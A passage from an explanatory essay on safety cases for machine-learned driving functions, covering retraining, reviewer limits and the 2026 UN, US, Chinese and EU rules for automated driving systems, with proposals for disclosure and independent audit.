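A reviewer can miss a fatal weakness because a safety case is too long. Haddon-Cave's list of faults in the military safety cases of the time includes excessive length, obscure language and a failure to see the main issues among the details. In the case for the braking function, a reader could find the two misses in 100 because the table has only five rows. The same result would be much easier to overlook on page 900 of a report in which every other test passed.

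Diagrams help somewhat, because a reviewer can follow one branch from the top claim to its evidence without reading everything else. Loba and colleagues value structured notations for this reason. But a diagram gives trivial and vital claims boxes of the same size. Developers could help by listing at the front the few claims whose failure would be most dangerous and the weakest evidence for each. For the braking function, the list would begin with claims C and E.

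### What survives retraining

A learned component adds a problem that the Nimrod's safety case did not have. The developers may replace every weight in the network a few months after finishing the case. For example, the braking team might retrain the network on new pictures but leave the rest of the car unchanged. Critics could then reasonably ask whether anything in the safety case is still true.

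| Evidence in the safety case | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and limits on risk | Still valid if the car is used in the same way and on the same roads |
| Checks of data and labels | Needed again for the new pictures |
| Miss rates for adults and children | No longer valid for the new version |
| Proof that the monitor follows its rule | Still valid if the monitor's program and inputs are unchanged |
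| How often the monitor catches failures | Needs a new test, since the network may fail in different ways |
| Tests on the car's own computer | Needed again |

Retraining therefore voids the results that matter most to claims B and C, but not the whole case. AMLAS requires developers to repeat the deployment stage for every update, and Chen and colleagues include updating the safety case among the tasks that follow a change. A clear structure shows which claims depended on the old weights.

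A team can reuse its old test pictures, but if it keeps adjusting a neural network until the network passes, the network will gradually become fitted to those pictures. The test results will then look better than its performance on the road. An independent tester therefore has to keep some pictures secret from the team and replace them from time to time, which is expensive when the pictures must include hundreds of partly hidden children.

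### Whether safety cases improve safety

Many industries use safety cases, but there is little direct evidence of how many accidents they prevent. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins dismiss some criticisms of safety cases, such as the idea that developers only ever write them at the end, but take others seriously, including confirmation bias. They also point out that for most safety activities, nobody has established whether they are effective and worth their cost. Habli and Hawkins helped to develop AMLAS, so they have no obvious reason to understate the evidence in favour of safety cases.

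The effect of safety cases on accident rates would be difficult to study because serious accidents are rare, and an industry that introduces safety cases often changes its inspections and training at the same time. Researchers could more easily test whether a safety case helps people find mistakes, which is one of the main reasons for writing the argument down. They could give one group of reviewers a safety case with several deliberate flaws, give another group the same evidence as an ordinary report, and count how many flaws each group found. This experiment would not measure how many lives safety cases save.

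The same kind of experiment could test AI reviewers. Yu and colleagues cite several studies that used language models to generate safety cases or look for defeaters, including one on the driving software Baidu Apollo. Generating a case is riskier than looking for defeaters, because an engineer can dismiss a foolish defeater in a few minutes but may approve a dangerous car if the model writes a convincing argument for a false claim. Language models are very good at producing plausible text for any conclusion they are given, so using one to draft a case could make confirmation bias worse.

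A company could safely begin by asking a model to attack a case that people had written, provided that people also kept looking for flaws themselves. It could plant a few known mistakes, such as a claim that the miss rate is below 3% supported by only two misses in 100 trials, and see how many the model found. A model that missed most of them would still do harm if reviewers stopped looking because of its clean report.

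## What regulators require and what outsiders can check

Reviewers can challenge a safety case only if they have a copy. The law of the country where a company wants to sell the car determines whether the company must provide one and what happens if reviewers find a serious flaw.

*Accountability* has four parts, and it fails if any is missing: someone gives an account, someone else can demand and judge it, evidence lets the judge check it, and a bad account has consequences. If the makers of the hypothetical braking function tell a regulator that it missed 2 of 100 children, and the regulator cannot stop the sale, they have informed the regulator but are hardly accountable to it. A regulator with the power to stop the sale still cannot judge the function if all it receives is the sentence "all tests passed". Liability law can make a company pay after a crash, but the rules described here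 mostly concern what the company must show before a crash or soon after one.

### Two UN instruments with different dates

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum on vehicle standards voted for two sets of rules for automated driving systems (ADS). Their technical requirements are closely aligned, but their legal effects differ. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty among countries that mostly use *type approval*, where an authority must approve a model before anyone may sell it. These countries also recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 belongs to a 1998 treaty that includes the United States, China and Canada. *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (Covington, Inside Global Tech, 2026) explains that a GTR is a non-binding template, and each country decides whether and how to turn it into law.

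Regulation No. 185 should enter into force around 30 January 2027 for members of the 1958 treaty. A notice that the United Nations (2026) sent them on 30 July still calls the regulation a draft, and it will become law for them unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. Some reports gave the wrong impression of this timing. For example, Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* predicted that the rules would take effect in about a month.

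The GTR entered the treaty's Global Registry on the day of the vote, with 12 members in favour and Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstaining, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says each country should begin incorporating some or all of the GTR, and must explain in writing if it decides it can't. The GTR will not become binding everywhere on a single date.

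Guidance on how to apply the two instruments may arrive after Regulation No. 185 takes effect. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the guidance's possible adoption date. Authorities could therefore receive their first applications before they have agreed on how to interpret the rules.

The rules apply to systems that can do all the driving within their operational design domain (ODD), even if a person has to take over when asked. They do not cover ordinary driver assistance, so they would apply to the hypothetical braking function only if it were part of a self-driving car.

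### The competent and careful driver

An automated driving system (ADS) must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, who is sometimes tired or drunk, but the rules don't set a numerical threshold. Under proposed guidance text, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would be asked to explain how they determine and apply the benchmark. They could combine several methods, and "no single approach is presumed better".

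The choice of method can decide whether a car passes. Suppose a child steps out 25 metres ahead of a car that brakes at 7 m/s². A manufacturer might call each of the following three drivers competent and careful.

| Benchmark driver | Speed | Reaction time | Distance needed to stop | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts quickly | 50 km/h | 0.75 seconds | 24 metres | Stops in time |
| Reacts more slowly | 50 km/h | 1.2 seconds | 30 metres | Hits the child at about 31 km/h |
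| Reacts more slowly but expects children | 30 km/h | 1.2 seconds | 15 metres | Stops in time |

If the manufacturer chooses the second driver, its car can hit the child at 30 km/h and still slightly outperform the benchmark. Waymo's comparison after the Santa Monica crash also changed the driver but kept the speed. An approval authority therefore has to examine the hypothetical driver as closely as the car.

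### What the manufacturer must show

The company needs a *safety management system*, the procedures and duties for finding and controlling risks from design until the vehicles leave service. Auditors examine this system, and the obligations also apply to suppliers and software developers, as the law firm Bennett Jones explains on Mondaq. For the braking function, an auditor could ask who checks the labelling contractor's work. The auditor would then know whether someone has that job, but would still need other evidence that the network detects children.

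Evidence about the vehicle itself goes into a safety case, which must draw on simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. Amendments from June 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, require manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools. An assessor can use that record to judge how far to trust the simulation results.

In March 2026, Japan's representative told the UN forum that the draft rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). This is sensible, because if manufacturers knew the 50 scenes in an official test, they could train a network to handle those 50 and learn little about how it performs elsewhere. But relying less on fixed tests makes the result depend much more on the assessor's judgement.

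### What the rules say about learned software

Bennett Jones lists a "prohibition on self-modifying AI" among the requirements, but the explanation under that heading describes only the framework's assumption that the software will not learn in the vehicle in a way that changes its driving in real time. In December 2025, the trade associations CLEPA and OICA submitted a paper to clarify the draft's "statement on use of artificial intelligence", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025).

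An assumption marks the limit of what the drafters had in mind, but it does not forbid going further. A company that went beyond that limit would still have no agreed way to show that its car was safe, and a car that changed its own weights overnight would no longer match its safety case. "Prohibition" is therefore a fair description of the likely effect, but Bennett Jones's own explanation does not support it as a description of the text.

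It is less clear whether a manufacturer must submit evidence about training data, or separate results for children, adults and cyclists. GlobalAutoRegs' summaries of the GTR proposal and the draft guidance include neither requirement, though they cover subjects such as safety management, simulation, the safety case and monitoring. A summary can leave out a detailed clause, so this is only weak evidence that no such requirement exists.

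The rules include a table of how pedestrians, cyclists and animals behave. In May 2026, experts discussed whether animals should count as "other road users", and some asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects. Such a table is useful for choosing test scenes, but it can include a pedestrian who steps into the road without requiring the company to test children and adults separately. Unless the full text requires this, an authority that wants the miss rate for children will have to ask for it when it reviews the safety case.

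### Reports and recorders after the sale

According to Bennett Jones, manufacturers must also report critical events in service promptly, submit follow-up reports within 30 days where required, and provide safety data annually. Reportable events include collisions, driving outside the ODD, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents and unauthorised modifications, so authorities will learn of some dangerous events that injured nobody. The firm's list does not include traffic violations, although driving past a stopped school bus is dangerous even without a collision.

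The vehicle must also allow someone to end automated driving remotely, and must keep it off until someone restores authorisation. That could stop a whole fleet quickly, which is valuable when every car runs the same weights. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for failures across a fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

For investigators, the most important new equipment is the *data storage system for automated driving* (DSSAD). It records when someone switches the system on or off, when the car leaves its ODD, and when it falls back to a safer state. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* explains that it also stores continuous data on the vehicle's motion and sensors around a collision. A May 2026 amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs proposed storing images from seven seconds before the triggering event to seven seconds after.

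A seven-second recording would have covered the whole sequence before the Tempe crash, but pictures alone would not have shown how the software's labels changed. Without Uber's logs, an investigator would have had to replay the pictures and other sensor data through the same version of the software to see those changes. A recorder is therefore much more useful if the manufacturer must also keep every version it has installed.

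Some failures would leave little record. When a remote assistant's wrong answer led a Waymo to pass a school bus in Austin, there was no collision to trigger a detailed recording. The UN group has listed remote assistance as a subject for later work. It expects to finish drafting the next phase of amendments by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the international motoring federation FIA calls the rules a beginning rather than a "definitive validation" of the technology.

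### Self-certification in the United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. NHTSA does not approve each model first, but it can investigate afterwards and require a recall. No federal standard yet specifies how well an ADS must drive. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) says the agency began developing one on 10 March 2026.

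The United States voted for the GTR, but it may find the central part, the safety case, hard to copy into a federal standard. NHTSA explains that a federal standard must set performance requirements in objective terms, with objective tests that let manufacturers make sure their vehicles comply. A requirement to stop for a child-sized dummy at 50 km/h could meet that condition, but a requirement to have a convincing safety case probably could not, since two competent reviewers can disagree about the same case.

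Some companies do have to make a case to the regulator before deployment. A vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals may not meet standards written for human drivers, in which case its maker needs an exemption. NHTSA publishes the application, takes public comments and then announces its decision. Since June 2025, it has planned to attach operating terms that it can change later, for example to let a low-speed local service expand as its software improves. The agency could also tighten the terms after an incident.

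A robotaxi with ordinary controls can avoid this process. More vehicles may avoid it in future, because NHTSA is also rewriting the standards that make exemptions necessary. For instance, it has proposed that vehicles without manual controls need not meet the rules on windscreen wipers and defrosters. This change is sensible, since these vehicles have no human driver who needs a clear windscreen. But whenever a company no longer needs an exemption, the public loses a chance to comment in advance.

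Most accountability in the United States therefore begins after a crash. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving an automated driving system or a driver-assistance system that controls both steering and speed. Before that, it relied on journalists, police referrals and voluntary reports from companies to learn of these crashes. From June to December 2025, it received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver assistance. By July 2026, its follow-up work on such reports had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

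NHTSA publishes companies' crash reports online, so outsiders can study individual crashes, but for most companies they lack the mileage data needed to calculate crash rates. In June 2025 the agency stopped requiring reports of some kinds of crash that had seldom led to follow-up. This saves work for the agency and the companies, but a researcher comparing 2024 with 2026 could mistake the effect of the new reporting rules for an improvement in driving. NHTSA plans to make its crash-reporting order a permanent regulation.

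### China and the European Union

China has turned the UN template into binding law faster than the United States. Its mandatory standard GB 44721:2026, published on 30 July 2026, applies to new types of vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. It covers passenger and goods vehicles at Level 3, where the ADS may need a person as a fallback, and Level 4, where it needs none within its ODD. China's representative told UN colleagues in January that the national rules were based on the GTR draft, with additional and more detailed provisions.

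GlobalAutoRegs summarises one such provision, for a Level 3 car whose driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. The car must be able to change lanes, aim to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic, and switch on its hazard lights. If a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe to reach, it must at least stop within its lane. A tester can check all of this from outside the car, without understanding the software's weights. Writing a similar rule for whether the car will recognise a child in an unusual coat is much harder.

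The EU already has type approval for fully automated vehicles. Under an EU regulation, approval authorities or their technical services (designated testing organisations) assess the automated driving system. Covington expects the EU to add Regulation No. 185 to this framework soon.

Most of the duties that the EU's AI Act of 2024 sets for high-risk AI systems do not apply directly to products covered by the laws on vehicles, civil aviation and rail, which the Act lists separately. Its high-risk requirements include suitably representative training data and, where appropriate, information on how the system performs for particular groups of people, the two kinds of evidence missing from the summaries of the UN rules. The European Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes technical rules under the transport laws. For aircraft, this is happening through EASA's draft rules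 on AI. A carmaker therefore can't treat compliance with the AI Act as proof that its braking network is safe, and a parent can't yet use the Act to find out how often the network fails to detect children.

| Rules | Who gives the account, and to whom | Main evidence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Manufacturer to an approval authority, before sale | Audited safety management, safety case, tests | No approval |
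| US federal law | Manufacturer to NHTSA, mostly after sale | Own certification, crash reports, investigations | Recall |
| GB 44721:2026 | Manufacturer to the Chinese authorities | Compliance with detailed requirements | No lawful sale of a type that fails |
| EU AI Act | Mostly through the transport laws above and their equivalents for aircraft and rail | Whatever those laws come to require | Set by those laws |

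### What an outsider can see

The second column of that table does not include the public. Under the UN rules, the safety case goes to an approval authority or another designated assessor, and none of the published summaries mentions a duty to release it. A company may voluntarily publish parts of its case, but it chooses which parts.

Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, anyone retrieving recorder data must be able to use an interface that follows a publicly available standard, which should make the data easier to read. In vehicles with manual controls, a screen must also show when the system was on or off, within the limits of data-protection law. This could settle many arguments about whether the car or the driver was in control. But a standard interface does not give anyone the right to read the data. An injured pedestrian's family has no access to the car's screen and may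 still need a court order for the rest, and the Benavides case showed how hard such evidence can be to obtain.

Assessors are not all independent in the same way. A technical service must answer to the authority that designated it, but the manufacturer often pays for its work and may give it more. Under mutual recognition, a country can also accept a car that another country has approved. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the draft's requirements on the competence of authorities applied to the accepting countries too. Britain's representative said that they applied only to the authority that grants the approval. A car approved by a less experienced authority could therefore be used in many other countries, whose experts need not have examined the safety case.

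Regulators have admitted that expertise is a problem. A proposal for a UN working group on AI, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, says that approval authorities and their technical services "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how manufacturers develop safety-critical AI. The resulting group is still drafting its reference document. According to UNECE, France raised the need to be able to check such systems as early as 2022.

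An auditor can challenge a learned model without reading its million weights, but needs to know which cases to check. Suppose the people who labelled the braking function's pictures skipped every half-hidden child, and that such children appear in 1 in 1,000 pictures. An auditor who checks 1,000 pictures at random has a 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, chance of seeing none of the errors. Even if one turns up, a single bad label in 1,000 looks like excellent work. An auditor who knows the usual weaknesses of pedestrian detectors would ask for 100 pictures of children beside parked cars and find the problem in an afternoon.

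### Secrecy and disclosure

Manufacturers have some good reasons to keep a safety case confidential. A complete case can reveal how a company collects rare scenes or designs its monitors, methods that may have taken years to develop. It can also describe weaknesses that someone could exploit before the company repairs them. Engineers who expect a competitor or a hostile lawyer to read their doubts may also stop writing them down, which would make the case less useful to everybody.

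The argument for disclosure is that pedestrians bear much of the risk without having agreed to it. They can't judge whether a limit of 3% for children is acceptable if nobody tells them it exists. Outside experts may also spot mistakes that the company and its assessor share, such as the assumption that the Nimrod aircraft was safe anyway.

These arguments mostly apply to different parts of the same document. Under NHTSA's existing procedure, companies that submit confidential information in its consultations supply a complete copy with the confidential parts marked, a redacted version for the public, and their reasons for secrecy. Regulators could ask for a safety case in the same two versions.

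For the braking function, the public version could give the operational design domain (ODD), the limit for each group, how many people were in the test and how many were missed, and the software version. Readers could then see that a test on 100 children was too small. A competitor would learn almost nothing about how to build the network.

Publishing only percentages would be a mistake, because newspapers that ranked companies by percentage could reward one that had tested less. A company that tested 20 children and missed none would report 0%, although its true miss rate could be as high as 14%. A rival that missed 17 of 850 would report 2% and rank lower, despite having much better evidence that its rate was below 3%.

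Independent auditors could examine the parts that remain secret. They would need access to the data and the model, freedom to choose their own tests, and a fee that did not depend on the result. An authority could appoint them and recover the cost from manufacturers through a levy. The auditors should publish what they tested and what they found, because outsiders would have to take a certificate alone on trust.
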